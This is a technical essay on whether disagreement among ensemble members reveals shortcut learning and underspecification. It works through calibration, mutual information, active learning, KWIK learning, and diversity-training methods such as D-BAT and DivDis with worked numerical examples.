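Ensemble disagreement measures differences in the models' predicted labels, not in the features behind them. Networks that rely on the same shortcut feature, such as grass, can make different mistakes, so an ensemble can show plenty of disagreement even when all its members share that shortcut. Conversely, models from different companies may give the same wrong answer for different reasons.

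### Different mistakes from the same feature

Suppose that every member of a large ensemble labels animals by the landscape, but that on each photograph each member has an independent 5% chance of slipping and giving the other label. The slips stand for everything else that varies between seeds, such as which odd training images a network has memorized. On ordinary photographs, where the landscape matches the animal, each member is 95% accurate. Two members disagree when exactly one of them slips, which has a probability of

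$$2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.095$$

The calculation is the same for conflict inputs such as cows on sand, because every member still tends to predict the label associated with the landscape. Disagreement is again 9.5%, but members are now wrong 95% of the time, because they are right only when they don't predict that label.

If half of the members use shape instead, with the same rate of slips, the figures for ordinary photographs don't change, because both rules give the same label. On conflict inputs, two members that use the same feature still disagree 9.5% of the time, but two that use different features disagree 90.5%. In a large ensemble, about half of the pairs are of each kind, so the average disagreement is about 50%.

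| Ensemble | Disagreement, ordinary | Error per member, ordinary | Disagreement, conflict | Error per member, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All members use landscape | 9.5% | 5% | 9.5% | 95% |
| Half use landscape, half use shape | 9.5% | 5% | 50% | 50% on average |

An engineer who has only ordinary held-out photographs can't tell these two ensembles apart. Dividing disagreement by the error rate, as Fort and colleagues do, gives 1.9 for both, the value for networks with unrelated mistakes. Conflict inputs would distinguish them, but with those the engineer could measure reliance on the landscape directly.

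### A lower bound on what the data leave open

High disagreement does say something about underspecification. Let d(f, g) be the share of some set of inputs on which functions f and g give different labels, and let Q be the distribution of functions that a pipeline returns across random seeds. If all of those functions belong to the near-optimal set $\mathcal{F}^*$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{f,g\sim Q}\,[d(f,g)] \;\le\; \max_{f,g\in\mathcal{F}^*} d(f,g)$$

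because an average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it. The left side is the expected disagreement between two seeds. The right side is the furthest apart that two near-optimal functions can be on those inputs. If seeds disagree on 30% of cows on sand, then $\mathcal{F}^*$ contains two functions that disagree on at least 30% of them. If seeds never disagree, the right side could still be anything from 0 to 1.

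Training more seeds gives a better estimate of the left side only. Suppose that 32 out of 32 networks rely on one feature, as in a single round of the collage experiment by Teney and colleagues. The largest share p of seeds that could lead to another feature, at 95% confidence, satisfies

$$(1-p)^{32} = 0.05$$

which gives a p of about 9%. With 160 networks it falls below 2%. These limits describe what training tends to return, and they would be the same whether the data permitted one other rule or a thousand. In the main slab dataset of Shah and colleagues, at least 50 rules classify every example correctly, and the trained networks used one of them.

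The bound is about functions, though, and functions can differ through slips alone. The ensemble that uses only landscape has a disagreement of 9.5% on conflict inputs, although its members all use the same main feature. If the animals were too blurred for any network to use their shape, the same slips would still produce 9.5% disagreement, even though there would be no second usable feature. So disagreement can understate the range of features that fit the data, and it can also overstate how much the members differ in the features they use.

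### When disagreement equals the error rate

On ordinary data, disagreement between networks is a good estimate of their error rate. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks on the same data with different seeds and compared their predictions on new images. The share of images on which a pair disagreed was close to the share that each network got wrong, so developers could estimate the error rate without labels. This was surprising because disagreement could have been anywhere from zero to twice the error rate.

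In one experiment, ResNet-18s were trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. When only the starting weights differed, the average error was 33.7% and the average disagreement was 30.7%. When only the order of the images differed, the figures were 33.5% and 30.2%.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the rate at which two members disagree equals the error rate of a single member, on average over seeds, if the ensemble is calibrated, which here means that the share of members voting for a label matches how often that label is correct. For example, among photographs for which 80% of the members vote "cow" and the rest vote "camel", 80% show cows and 20% show camels. Two members disagree on an average of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of these photographs. A single member gets an average of 20% of the cows and 80% of the camels wrong, so its error rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, also 32%. The two rates are equal for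 every other vote share too, so they are equal for the dataset as a whole.

The ensemble has to be calibrated on the same images that the developer uses to measure disagreement. The ensemble with independent slips isn't calibrated even on ordinary photographs, where its disagreement is nearly twice its error. Suppose instead that 10% of the photographs are so unclear that every member guesses, and that all members follow the landscape on the rest without slipping. On ordinary photographs, the error and the disagreement are both 5%. On cows on sand, the disagreement is still 5%, but the error is 95%. A developer could confirm on held-out data that disagreement equals error, and then rely on this for images where the two differ widely.

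Jiang and colleagues tested whether the equality between disagreement and test error survives a change of data. They trained ResNet-50s on one of four kinds of picture (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the others. For pretrained networks, the equality roughly held for nine of the twelve changes. It failed when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, and when networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs. Jiang and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they don't have a theory of when to expect calibration.

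Kirsch and Gal (2022) object in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the method is circular. A developer needs labels to check whether the ensemble is calibrated on a new dataset, and with those labels the developer could count the errors directly. The final version of the original paper includes this caveat. Kirsch and Gal also found that calibration got worse as members disagreed more, even in distribution, so the estimate is least reliable when a developer most needs it. Calibration is also terrible when members agree because they share a shortcut.

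### Mutual information and the confidence of single networks

Counting labels ignores how confident each member is. Many researchers therefore use mutual information, which for an ensemble of M members is

$$I = H\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\Big) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Here $p_m$ is the list of probabilities that member m gives to the labels, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With two labels, H is 0 bits for a certain prediction and 1 bit for an even split. The first term is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction, and the second is the average uncertainty of the members. What remains is the uncertainty that comes from conflict between them. (For an ensemble it is the same quantity as the Jensen-Shannon divergence.)

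If three of five members give "cow" a probability of 100% and the other two give "camel" 100%, mutual information is 0.97 bits. If all five give each label 50%, it is 0, because their predictions are identical. It is also 0 if all five give "camel" 95%, whether the image shows a camel in a desert or a cow on a beach. Mutual information, like counting labels, therefore can't distinguish a correct consensus from a shared error.

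Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, and others after them, expected members to disagree more on unfamiliar data, where their shared training examples constrain them less. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this disagreement gives an ensemble a warning signal that a single network lacks. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues measured the variance of the members' predicted probabilities in ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. The unfamiliar data were newly collected photographs of the same classes and corrupted versions of the original test images.

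Variance was higher on out-of-distribution data, as earlier work had found. Abe and colleagues then compared images for which the individual members' predictions were, on average, equally uncertain. Among these images, the variance was nearly the same in and out of distribution. The overall rise therefore came from greater uncertainty in the individual networks' predictions, which can be measured with a single network.

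The variance of the members' predictions measures how much averaging them improves the Brier score. This score is the squared distance between a list of predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. For any input, the average score of the members minus the score of the ensemble is exactly the variance, whichever label is correct. In a large ensemble whose members each put all their probability on one label, the variance equals the expected disagreement, so disagreement also measures how much averaging helps.

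For an image of a cow on sand, members of the ensemble that uses only landscape have an average Brier score of 1.9, where 2 is the worst possible. Averaging their predictions lowers the score by 0.095, to 1.805. This removes the effect of the slips but doesn't change the members' reliance on landscape.

Abe and colleagues also compared four averaged ResNet-18s with a single wider network of about the same accuracy, and found that the gains from averaging and from widening correlated strongly across images. Disagreement on such data seems to reflect how hard an image is for a network of that size. None of the unfamiliar datasets had a known shortcut that conflicted with the intended feature, so the results don't directly show how disagreement behaves when the two conflict. But if variance follows the members' confidence, it should be very low when they all predict "camel" with high confidence.

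### When the shortcut is missing

The uncoloured zeros that Wimmer and colleagues tested are the main counterexample. Mutual information on them was close to its maximum. In this case, strong shortcuts coincided with more disagreement between ensemble members, and Wimmer and colleagues propose that shortcut learning may cause high disagreement.

The size of the effect is hard to judge. Wimmer and colleagues write that members conflicted on most of the zeros, but they plot only the least confident fifth of predictions. Three members that each picked one of the three labels at random would all differ on 22% of images, so a plot of the least confident fifth could show near-maximal conflict even if the members had been guessing independently. The networks certainly depended on colour. When colour always matched the label in training, they reached 41% accuracy on uncoloured versions of the familiar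 digits, compared with 97% for networks trained without colour.

An ensemble's members can agree on the wrong answer when a shortcut is misleading, yet disagree when it is missing. Suppose that a member's score for "cow" is $3z + b$, where z is +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and b is a number between −0.5 and 0.5 that depends on the seed. Training barely constrains b, because the score has the correct sign for every training photograph whatever b is. For a cow on sand, the scores lie between −3.5 and −2.5, so every member predicts "camel" and disagreement is 0. For a cow in front of a blank wall, z is 0 and the score is just b, so about half of the members predict "cow" and half "camel", and disagreement is about 50%.

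The members in this sketch are unsure about the wall, whereas the members in the experiment were confident about the zeros. This may be because a white stroke on a screen contains red, green and blue at full strength. If each of those colours stood for a label in training, an uncoloured digit may have given the networks strong evidence for all three labels.

None of the test images in the experiment had the colour cue. A conflict input would be a digit from the first group in the colour of the second, and the convergence view predicts that the members would agree on it. Wimmer and colleagues accept that members can all settle on the same shortcut without disagreeing, and some of their results suggest this. When the cue was a single coloured pixel that always matched the label, the members disagreed less, and their agreement increased during training.

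You can't tell from accuracy alone which of these things is happening. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18s on images of a handwritten digit above a piece of clothing, both of which predicted the label. When they blacked out the digit, accuracy fell from 99.95% to 50.75%. A network that gave the same label to every image without a digit would score 50% on a balanced test set. Two such networks would disagree on 0% of images if they picked the same label and on 100% if they picked opposite labels.

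The absence of a shortcut cue can also predict a label. In another dataset from Murali and colleagues, images with one label had a small white patch and images with the other label had none. Removing the patch from an image creates a conflict input, because the lack of a patch predicts the second label. The ink marks on skin photographs in the study by D'Amour and colleagues could work in the same way. If doctors mark mostly suspicious lesions, an ensemble that relied on ink would probably agree that an unmarked cancer was harmless. A developer can use high disagreement to detect a missing cue only if the models haven't learned to associate its absence with a label.

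### Errors that all members share

Statisticians split prediction error into variance, which is how much predictions scatter around their average, and bias, which is how far that average is from the truth. Code the labels as 0 and 1, with 1 as the correct label, and let q be the share of members that predict it. The error rate on that input is then

$$1-q = \underbrace{(1-q)^2}_{\text{bias squared}} + \underbrace{q(1-q)}_{\text{variance}}$$

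In a large ensemble, disagreement is twice the variance of the members' predictions. Suppose each member classifies photographs by landscape alone and randomly departs from the landscape-based answer 5% of the time. An ordinary photograph, where the landscape matches the animal, then has a squared bias of 0.0025 and a variance of 0.0475. A photograph of a cow on sand has the same variance but a squared bias of 0.9025. Disagreement reflects only the variance, which makes up 95% of the error on the ordinary photograph and 5% of the error on the cow on sand.

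Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* that this problem affects every method that estimates epistemic uncertainty from the spread of several predictions. They trained ten networks to fit a curve that wiggled sharply on the left, where the data had almost no noise, and was smooth on the right. All the networks missed the wiggles in much the same way, so the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed low there. Its estimate of the noise was too high because training had treated the shared misfit as randomness in the data.

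They recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. The misfit on the curve shows up on held-out data, but shared reliance on grass causes no extra error unless the data includes cows away from grass. Otherwise, someone has to know or suspect that grass is the wrong feature.

Jiménez and colleagues' second criticism is that a deep ensemble captures only part of the variance. Its members are all trained on the same dataset, so their spread doesn't include how much the predictions would change with a different sample of data. To estimate the full variance, they drew 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each. The deep ensemble's estimate was lower.

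Jain and Bates report results more favourable to ensembles. They split mutual information into a part due to the seed and a part due to the sample of data, and found that the seed's part was usually larger. This is compatible with the less favourable findings, because the seed's part can be the larger of the two and still be well short of the total.

Adding the part due to the data would still not expose a shared shortcut. Jain and Bates imitate new samples by reweighting the existing training examples. If every cow in the dataset stands on grass, no choice of weights produces a cow on sand. Their theorem also assumes that enough data would single out one correct setting of the model, an assumption that an underspecified dataset violates. The theorem supports using ensembles when the uncertainty comes from having too few examples, but not when it comes from the two features always appearing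 together in the data.

### Choosing which images to label

In active learning, a program picks the unlabelled examples that would be most useful to train on, and a person labels them. The program often picks the examples the current model is least certain about. If models were uncertain about conflict inputs, the program would pick the images of cows on sand, and training on them would correct the shortcut.

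*Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) tested this on image datasets with known shortcuts. One experiment used a pool of 4,000 coloured digits from four sources. Colour predicted the label in the usual way in three sources, but the relation was reversed in the fourth, which held 10% of the images. The program received the source of each image, but no information that one source was different. The table gives the average number of labels needed to reach a given accuracy on the worst-performing combination of colour and label.

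| How the program picked images | 60% accuracy | 70% accuracy | 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | never | never | never |
| Most uncertain images | 350 | 736 | never |
| Equal numbers from each source | 257 | 360 | never |
| From the most uncertain source | 67 | 106 | 427 |

Picking uncertain images worked better than picking at random, but it needed about five to seven times as many labels as the best method, which averaged uncertainty over each source before choosing. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues explain that conflict inputs are more uncertain on average, but many of them still get confident wrong predictions, and selecting images by their individual uncertainty misses those.

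They prove the first part for a simple classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the intended feature and the shortcut. The two contributions add when the features agree and partly cancel when they conflict, which brings the score closer to zero and makes the prediction less certain. With weights of 1 and 0.6, the typical score is 1.6 on an ordinary input and 0.4 on a conflict input.

The proof covers only classifiers that give the intended feature some weight. If that weight were 0, the typical score would have a size of 0.6 on both kinds of input, so its size would not distinguish conflict inputs from the others. On this account, uncertainty identifies conflict inputs best when the network already uses the intended feature, and it fails when the network has ignored that feature.

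This is indirect evidence about deep ensembles, because the study used a single network and switched off random units to get a range of predictions. Networks trained from separate seeds usually differ more than these variants do, so an ensemble might have found more of the conflict inputs. The main uncertainty score was the average entropy of the predictions, not their disagreement. Choosing individual images by mutual information also did worse than the source-level method. The gap between methods was much smaller on celebrity photographs, which the researchers attribute to the shortcut (gender) being harder to learn than the intended feature (hair colour).

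### A learner that asks only when its hypotheses disagree

Some AI safety proposals depend on disagreement to decide when to involve a person. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes a problem called inductive ambiguity identification. The aim is to build a system that detects when its training data don't settle the label of a new input, and asks a person only in those cases.

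In a well-known parable, an army trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all the photographs of American tanks on cloudy days, so the network learned to measure brightness. A better system would detect that it had no examples of Soviet tanks under clouds and request clarification.

"Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning starts with a set of hypotheses, which are possible rules for labelling inputs. For each new input, the program compares the predictions of all the hypotheses that still fit the data. If the predictions are close enough, it gives an answer. If not, it requests a label from a person and discards the hypotheses that the label contradicts. Given a sunny photograph of an American tank, the brightness rule predicts "Soviet" and the tank rule predicts "American", so the program requests a label,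 which eliminates the brightness rule.

For some simple sets of hypotheses, KWIK algorithms are mathematically guaranteed to almost certainly make no serious errors and ask only a limited number of questions. The guarantee requires the correct hypothesis to be in the set from the start. MIRI's 2017 talk on the same agenda, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, lists this assumption among the method's main problems, since the real world is usually more complicated than any hypothesis a program can represent. Taylor and colleagues add that efficient algorithms exist only for simple cases, such as a short list of hypotheses or rules with a few linear weights.

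When the hypotheses are large neural networks, a deep ensemble is a natural but imperfect replacement for that set, because it contains only the functions that training returned. A KWIK learner starts with every hypothesis in its set and drops only those that the data rule out. If every network in the ensemble learns brightness, the tank rule is missing, even though the architecture could represent it and it fits the data perfectly. The program would then label the sunny American tank "Soviet" without asking anyone.

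Random slips by individual members would make the program request some labels, but no more often for conflict inputs than for ordinary photographs. Suppose that five members follow brightness, that each slips independently on 5% of inputs, and that the program requests a label whenever any member differs from the others. It would request labels for about 23% of ordinary photographs and 23% of conflict inputs, and the members would unanimously mislabel the other 77% of conflict inputs. With 20 members, it would request labels for about 64% of both kinds, so a larger ensemble catches more conflict inputs only by also sending more ordinary photographs to a person.

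The answer to a question would also be harder to use with an ensemble. When a person labels the sunny tank "American", a KWIK learner still has the tank rule and can keep using it. The same label contradicts every ensemble member that follows brightness, so the developers have to retrain with the new example included. The new networks may memorize it as an exception, as the networks in the noisy slab experiment did with examples that their preferred feature couldn't explain.

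## Whether training for disagreement uncovers the missed features

If every seed produces a network that measures brightness, training more seeds won't produce one that recognizes tanks. Diversity training might, because it trains several networks together or in turn and adds a pressure to differ from one another. It also tests the convergence view. If the resulting networks rely on other features but score as well as ordinary ones on held-out data, then their functions were in the near-optimal set all along, and training with different seeds had failed to find them. The scores must be comparable because a network pushed onto a much weaker feature is different without being near-optimal. A negative result is harder to interpret, since the data may contain no second usable feature or the pressure may have been the wrong kind.

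### Penalizing members that respond to the same inputs

Teney and colleagues compare networks by their input gradients, which describe how a network's score changes when each part of the input changes slightly. Two networks that both rely on the digit in a collage have large gradients at the same pixels. For members $g_i$ and $g_j$ and an input h, the similarity is

$$\delta_{ij}(h) = \nabla_h\, g_i^{*}(h)\cdot\nabla_h\, g_j^{*}(h)$$

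where $g^{*}$ is the score of the label that the network ranks highest. All the members train at once, and together they minimize

$$\sum_i R(g_i) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i\ne j}\sum_k \delta_{ij}(h_k)$$

Here $R(g_i)$ is the ordinary training loss of member i, the $h_k$ are the training examples, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The training loss forces the members to predict nearly the same outputs on the training examples. The penalty makes their predictions change in different directions away from those examples, so the members should diverge on unfamiliar inputs.

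On the four-block collages, some ensemble members learned the three blocks that networks trained with ordinary seeds had missed. The table shows the best score, in per cent, among 8, 32 or 96 networks on test images where only one block is informative.

| Block | 8 networks | 32 networks | 96 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 97.3 | 95.6 | 95.8 |
| SVHN house number | 82.1 | 81.8 | 84.7 |
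| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 59.6 | 69.2 | 71.7 |
| CIFAR-10 vehicle | 55.8 | 61.1 | 61.7 |

Each member usually specialized in one block. But networks this small predict the label less accurately from any of the three neglected blocks than from the digit. The collages therefore show that networks trained from different seeds missed features they could have learned, but not that they missed functions as accurate as the one they found.

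The gains on photographs were small. With 64 classifiers on the activity-recognition pictures, the best score rose from 64.9% to 67.1%. Two penalties that don't encourage diversity, one on large gradients and the other on large scores, each reached 67.0%, so encouraging diversity may not explain the gain. On PACS, which contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, Teney and colleagues trained on three kinds of picture and tested on the fourth. The best score averaged 84.2% with the diversity penalty and 82.9% without it.

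Picking the best of 64 networks by their accuracy on the test images can produce a gain by luck. To check, the researchers took the network that did best on the art images and tested how well it detected horses and people in a separate set of photographs. Its AUC was 79.7%, compared with 74.6% for the best ordinary network. This is reasonable evidence that training with the penalty uncovered something useful on PACS, but not that the ordinary networks had all relied on one shortcut.

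### Agreeing on labelled images and differing on unlabelled ones

Two later methods add a set of unlabelled images in which the shortcut and the intended feature sometimes conflict. For the cow classifier, this could be a folder of photographs that includes some cows on sand, which nobody has to find or label. Both methods train the members to fit the labelled photographs while giving different answers on the unlabelled ones.

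Pagliardini and colleagues train the networks one after another, in a method they call D-BAT. The first network trains in the ordinary way. The second minimizes its own training loss plus a multiple of the following penalty, added up over the unlabelled images:

$$A(x) = -\log\big[\,p_1(\text{cow})\,p_2(\text{camel}) + p_1(\text{camel})\,p_2(\text{cow})\,\big]$$

The sum in brackets is the probability that the networks give different labels, if each draws its label at random from its own predicted probabilities. Suppose the first network gives "camel" a probability of 95% for a cow on sand. If the second does too, the penalty is 2.35. If it gives "cow" 95% instead, the penalty is 0.10. The second network must still call a cow in a meadow "cow", and a rule based on shape gives both cows that label. Pagliardini and colleagues study a toy case with two binary features, in which the unlabelled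 data cover the combinations missing from training. They prove that if the first network uses one feature, the second uses only the other.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train all the members at once as separate heads on a shared network. They point out that disagreement alone doesn't guarantee different features, because a head could give the opposite label to every unlabelled image while still looking only at the landscape. Their method, DivDis, therefore penalizes any statistical dependence between the labels that two heads predict:

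$$I_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} p_{ij}(a,b)\,\log\frac{p_{ij}(a,b)}{p_i(a)\,p_j(b)}$$

Here $p_{ij}(a,b)$ is the share of unlabelled images that head i labels a and head j labels b, and $p_i(a)$ is the share that head i labels a. (In training, the method uses predicted probabilities in place of hard labels.) This is mutual information again, but between two heads' labels across many images. It is 0 when one head's label says nothing about the other's, and it is high both when the heads always agree and when they always disagree. The full objective is

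$$\sum_i R(f_i) + \lambda_1\sum_{i\ne j} I_{ij} + \lambda_2\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, p)$$

The last term keeps each head's overall mix of predicted labels close to an expected mix p, usually that of the training set. Without it, a head could meet the independence requirement by predicting "cow" for every unlabelled image.

### Results when the shortcut is perfect

Both groups trained their networks on data in which the shortcut always matched the label. The table compares ordinary single networks with the better of two networks or heads from diversity training. The figures are percentage accuracy, measured for D-BAT on images where the shortcut is random and for DivDis on the worst-performing combination of label and shortcut.

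| Method | Intended feature and shortcut | Ordinary | Diversity training |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | Shape and colour of a digit | 12.3 | 90.2 |
| D-BAT | Clothing and digit | 52.9 | 94.8 |
| D-BAT | Vehicle and digit | 50.0 | 73.3 |
| DivDis | Bird and background | 7.0 | 82.4 |
| DivDis | Open mouth and lipstick | 57.0 | 85.6 |
| DivDis | Meaning of a sentence pair and negation words | 22.8 | 71.5 |

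The second and fourth rows are especially useful. A network that scores 94.8% from the clothing alone is close to the accuracy of one that uses the digit, so it nearly meets the standard for having been in the near-optimal set. On the bird pictures, Lee and colleagues also tried a plain ensemble of two networks, which scored 34.8% on the worst group. Choosing the better member with the help of a few labelled test images raised this only to 36.0%, so the gain came from training the heads to differ and not from the extra labels. (Two networks trained with the gradient penalty scored 33.4%.)

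The evidence is still valid even though the unlabelled images gave these methods information that the models trained from different seeds didn't have, because whether a function belongs to the near-optimal set depends only on its score.

In a smaller experiment, Lee and colleagues trained networks on a task with three input numbers. Independently trained networks all used a roughly equal mix of the three, while each DivDis head leaned towards one. The independent networks therefore converged on a mixture of features rather than a single one, and diversity training separated features they were already using together.

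When shortcuts occur naturally, the results vary. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain used to treat it, so a network can detect the drain instead of the disease. An ordinary network had an AUC of 0.904 for patients with a drain and 0.717 for those without. DivDis raised the AUC for patients without a drain to 0.737 and left the other almost unchanged. On tissue slides from a new hospital, D-BAT raised accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1%, but on pictures of household and office objects it made almost no difference (50.4% against 51.1%). The tissue result suggests that networks trained from different seeds had missed a useful feature, although neither research group identified it.

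### Blocking the directions that earlier networks used

Yunis tried to produce different features without any unlabelled data. The method assumes that a network's most important features lie along the largest directions of its weight matrices, the same directions that Muon evens out. After training one network, Yunis took the three largest input directions of each matrix and stored them as the columns of a matrix V. The next network started from new weights, and training removed the part of every gradient G that lay along the stored directions:

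$$G' = G\,(I - VV^\top)$$

Each later round added three more directions per matrix to the list.

On MNIST-CIFAR, this method eventually made small fully connected networks use the vehicle, which training with Muon had not done. In the early rounds, replacing the digit with one from the other class made almost every prediction wrong, and replacing the vehicle changed almost nothing. In the later rounds, replacing the vehicle made more than 70% of predictions wrong. Pictures of the first layer's largest directions show that the first network had detectors for whole digits and the next ones had detectors for finer and finer curves. Patterns in the vehicle half appeared only once the method had blocked most of the usable signal in the digit.

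Every network fitted the training images almost perfectly, but error on held-out images rose over the rounds. Like the collages, this experiment shows that training for disagreement can get a network to use the vehicle, but not that it can do so without losing accuracy.

The method barely helped on larger image models. Yunis trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18s on small ImageNet images, joined their features, and trained a linear classifier on those features for CIFAR-100. Accuracy was 29.8% for ensembles that differed only in random seed and 30.4% for those trained with blocked directions. Yunis suspects that the later networks learned the same features with their hidden units in a different order, which would avoid the blocked directions.

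A penalty that ignores the order of the units did better. It compares which pairs of images two networks represent as similar in their middle layers, and raises the loss when the new network groups images the same way as an earlier one. Ensembles trained with it reached 35.7%, so networks trained from ordinary seeds on a large set of photographs had left a good deal of useful information unlearned. But as with Zhang and Bottou's joined networks, the original networks may hardly have used the extra information in their own answers.

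Yunis then trained language models on simple stories and measured their loss on a simplified version of Wikipedia, where lower is better. An ensemble of plain seeds had a loss of 7.68. Versions of the similarity penalty gave 7.69 to 7.72, and rewards for differing predictions gave 7.66 to 7.69. Giving more weight to words that an earlier model got wrong or was unsure about gave 7.65 or 7.66. None of these methods clearly beat plain seeds, given the variation between runs.

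The similarity penalty failed. It made the models' internal representations less alike, but the gradients of the ordinary language-modelling loss stayed as similar as before, so the models had satisfied the penalty without changing their predictions much. Yunis suggests that language modelling takes up so much of a network's capacity that little is left for a second solution. The experiment measured only average loss on new text, which could hide a change in how much the models relied on a particular shortcut.

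### The cost in accuracy

In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) argue that encouraging networks to make different predictions usually harms ensembles of large networks. They trained 574 ensembles with four kinds of penalty or reward for differing predictions. Encouraging differences improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks but worsened 61% of 134 ensembles of large ones. For an ensemble of three ResNet-18s on ImageNet, the strongest setting lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%. Discouraging differences mostly did not harm ensembles of large networks.

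Their explanation is that large networks are already confident and correct on most images. If four members all give "cow" a probability of 99% for a photograph of a cow, they can differ substantially only if at least one becomes less sure, which lowers the ensemble's average probability for "cow". Training for disagreement can't distinguish the images that the ensemble would otherwise get wrong from those it would get right. Most of the test images on which the members came to differ were ones an ordinary ensemble would have classified correctly.

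This is a serious objection to using such pressure to improve an ensemble's average accuracy, but it applies less to finding missed features. The penalties in the study acted on the labelled training images, where the right answer is known and the members ought to agree. D-BAT and DivDis apply their pressure to separate, unlabelled images, and Abe and colleagues note that earlier work had reported gains when methods used additional data. The goal also differs, because a developer looking for the shape rule needs only one good member and can discard the rest. Even so, unlabelled photographs usually include many ordinary cows in meadows, and pressure to disagree about those could do similar damage.

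### Members that only appear to differ

Networks trained together can also become more diverse by a numerical measure without learning anything new. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, studied ensembles trained to minimize the loss of their averaged prediction. They define diversity as the members' average loss minus the ensemble's loss. Suppose the correct value is 10 and two members both predict 10. If one moves to 15 and the other to 5, their average is still 10, but their diversity measured by squared error rises from 0 to 25.

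Something like this happened on four datasets where the networks predicted a number. Subtracting each member's constant shift typically removed about half of the apparent diversity. Leaving out a few members also made the ensemble much worse, as expected if the members' errors had been cancelling out. Five ResNet-18s trained this way on ImageNet reached 62.7% accuracy, compared with 68.1% for five trained independently.

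Training the networks one at a time prevents this trick, since an earlier network can no longer change to balance a later one. Yunis used this order for that reason, and D-BAT uses it too. Each D-BAT network also has to fit the labelled data by itself. But a later network can still differ in an easy way. Suppose the unlabelled photographs were all taken at dusk. The second network could classify by landscape in daylight and reverse its answers at dusk, which would satisfy both parts of the D-BAT objective without using the animal's shape. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that badly chosen unlabelled data can create a new shortcut.

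Networks can also satisfy a penalty on gradient similarity without learning different features. Images have many pixels, so their gradients are long vectors, which can be nearly orthogonal even when the networks rely on the same features. Lee and colleagues reimplemented the gradient penalty and found that it uncovered all four blocks on the original collages, but only the digit when they doubled the height and width of the images. The penalty also failed on the original collages when the networks shared most of their weights. Low gradient similarity is therefore no substitute for testing directly which features the networks rely on, as Yunis did by replacing digits and vehicles.

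### Which unlabelled images to use

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) shows that D-BAT and DivDis need different kinds of unlabelled data. The reason is clearest when there are equal numbers of cows and camels. For this case, the table compares two perfect rules on the unlabelled photographs, one based on landscape and the other on shape.

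| Share of photographs where landscape matches animal | Disagreement between the rules | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 bit |
| 25% | 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 75% | 25% | 0.19 bits |
| 100% | 0% | 1 bit |

D-BAT trains a second network to disagree with the first everywhere, which the shape rule does only in the top row. DivDis trains networks to be independent of each other, and the shape rule is independent of the first network only in the middle row. In the top row, DivDis gives the shape rule the largest possible penalty. Benoit and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained on MNIST-CIFAR, where accuracy fell by as much as 30 points when the mixture of unlabelled images differed from the one that suited each method best. When the shortcut matched the label in nearly all the unlabelled images, the accuracy of both methods fell to chance.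 A developer who doesn't know the shortcut can't tell which row applies.

The result also depends on the network. On standard datasets, including Waterbirds, switching from the best architecture or pretraining method to the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Benoit and colleagues could choose unlabelled data that let a fully connected network find the intended feature while a ResNet-18 stayed at chance, or the reverse. Training for disagreement rules out one shortcut, but many other functions fit the labels and differ from it, and which of them training finds depends on the same network biases as before.

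Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from using more than two networks. On the four-block collages, however, four DivDis heads had done better than two on every block, so extra members may help when the data contain more than two separate features.

### Choosing among the functions

Diversity training produces several functions that fit the labelled data, and a developer can't choose between them using ordinary held-out data. Teney and colleagues, like Benoit and colleagues, report results for the network that did best on the test images. A developer could not identify that network without extra information.

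The extra information can be cheap. Lee and colleagues rank the unlabelled images by how far the heads' predictions differ and ask a person to label the top few. For the cow classifier, these would include cows on sand, and a single label could show that the shape head was right. One label was enough on MNIST-CIFAR. If the person labels images at random instead, the number needed to pick the best of N heads with probability at least $1-\delta$ is

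$$m = \frac{2\,(\ln 2N - \ln \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the second best. With two heads, a gap of 50 percentage points and 95% certainty, this comes to 36 labels. With 64 heads and the same gap, it comes to 63.

Training an ensemble's heads to disagree can avoid the retraining that a plain ensemble needs when a person's label contradicts every member. If one head already recognizes tanks, the developers can keep that head. But if no head has learned the right rule, the developers can't select it, however many labels they collect.

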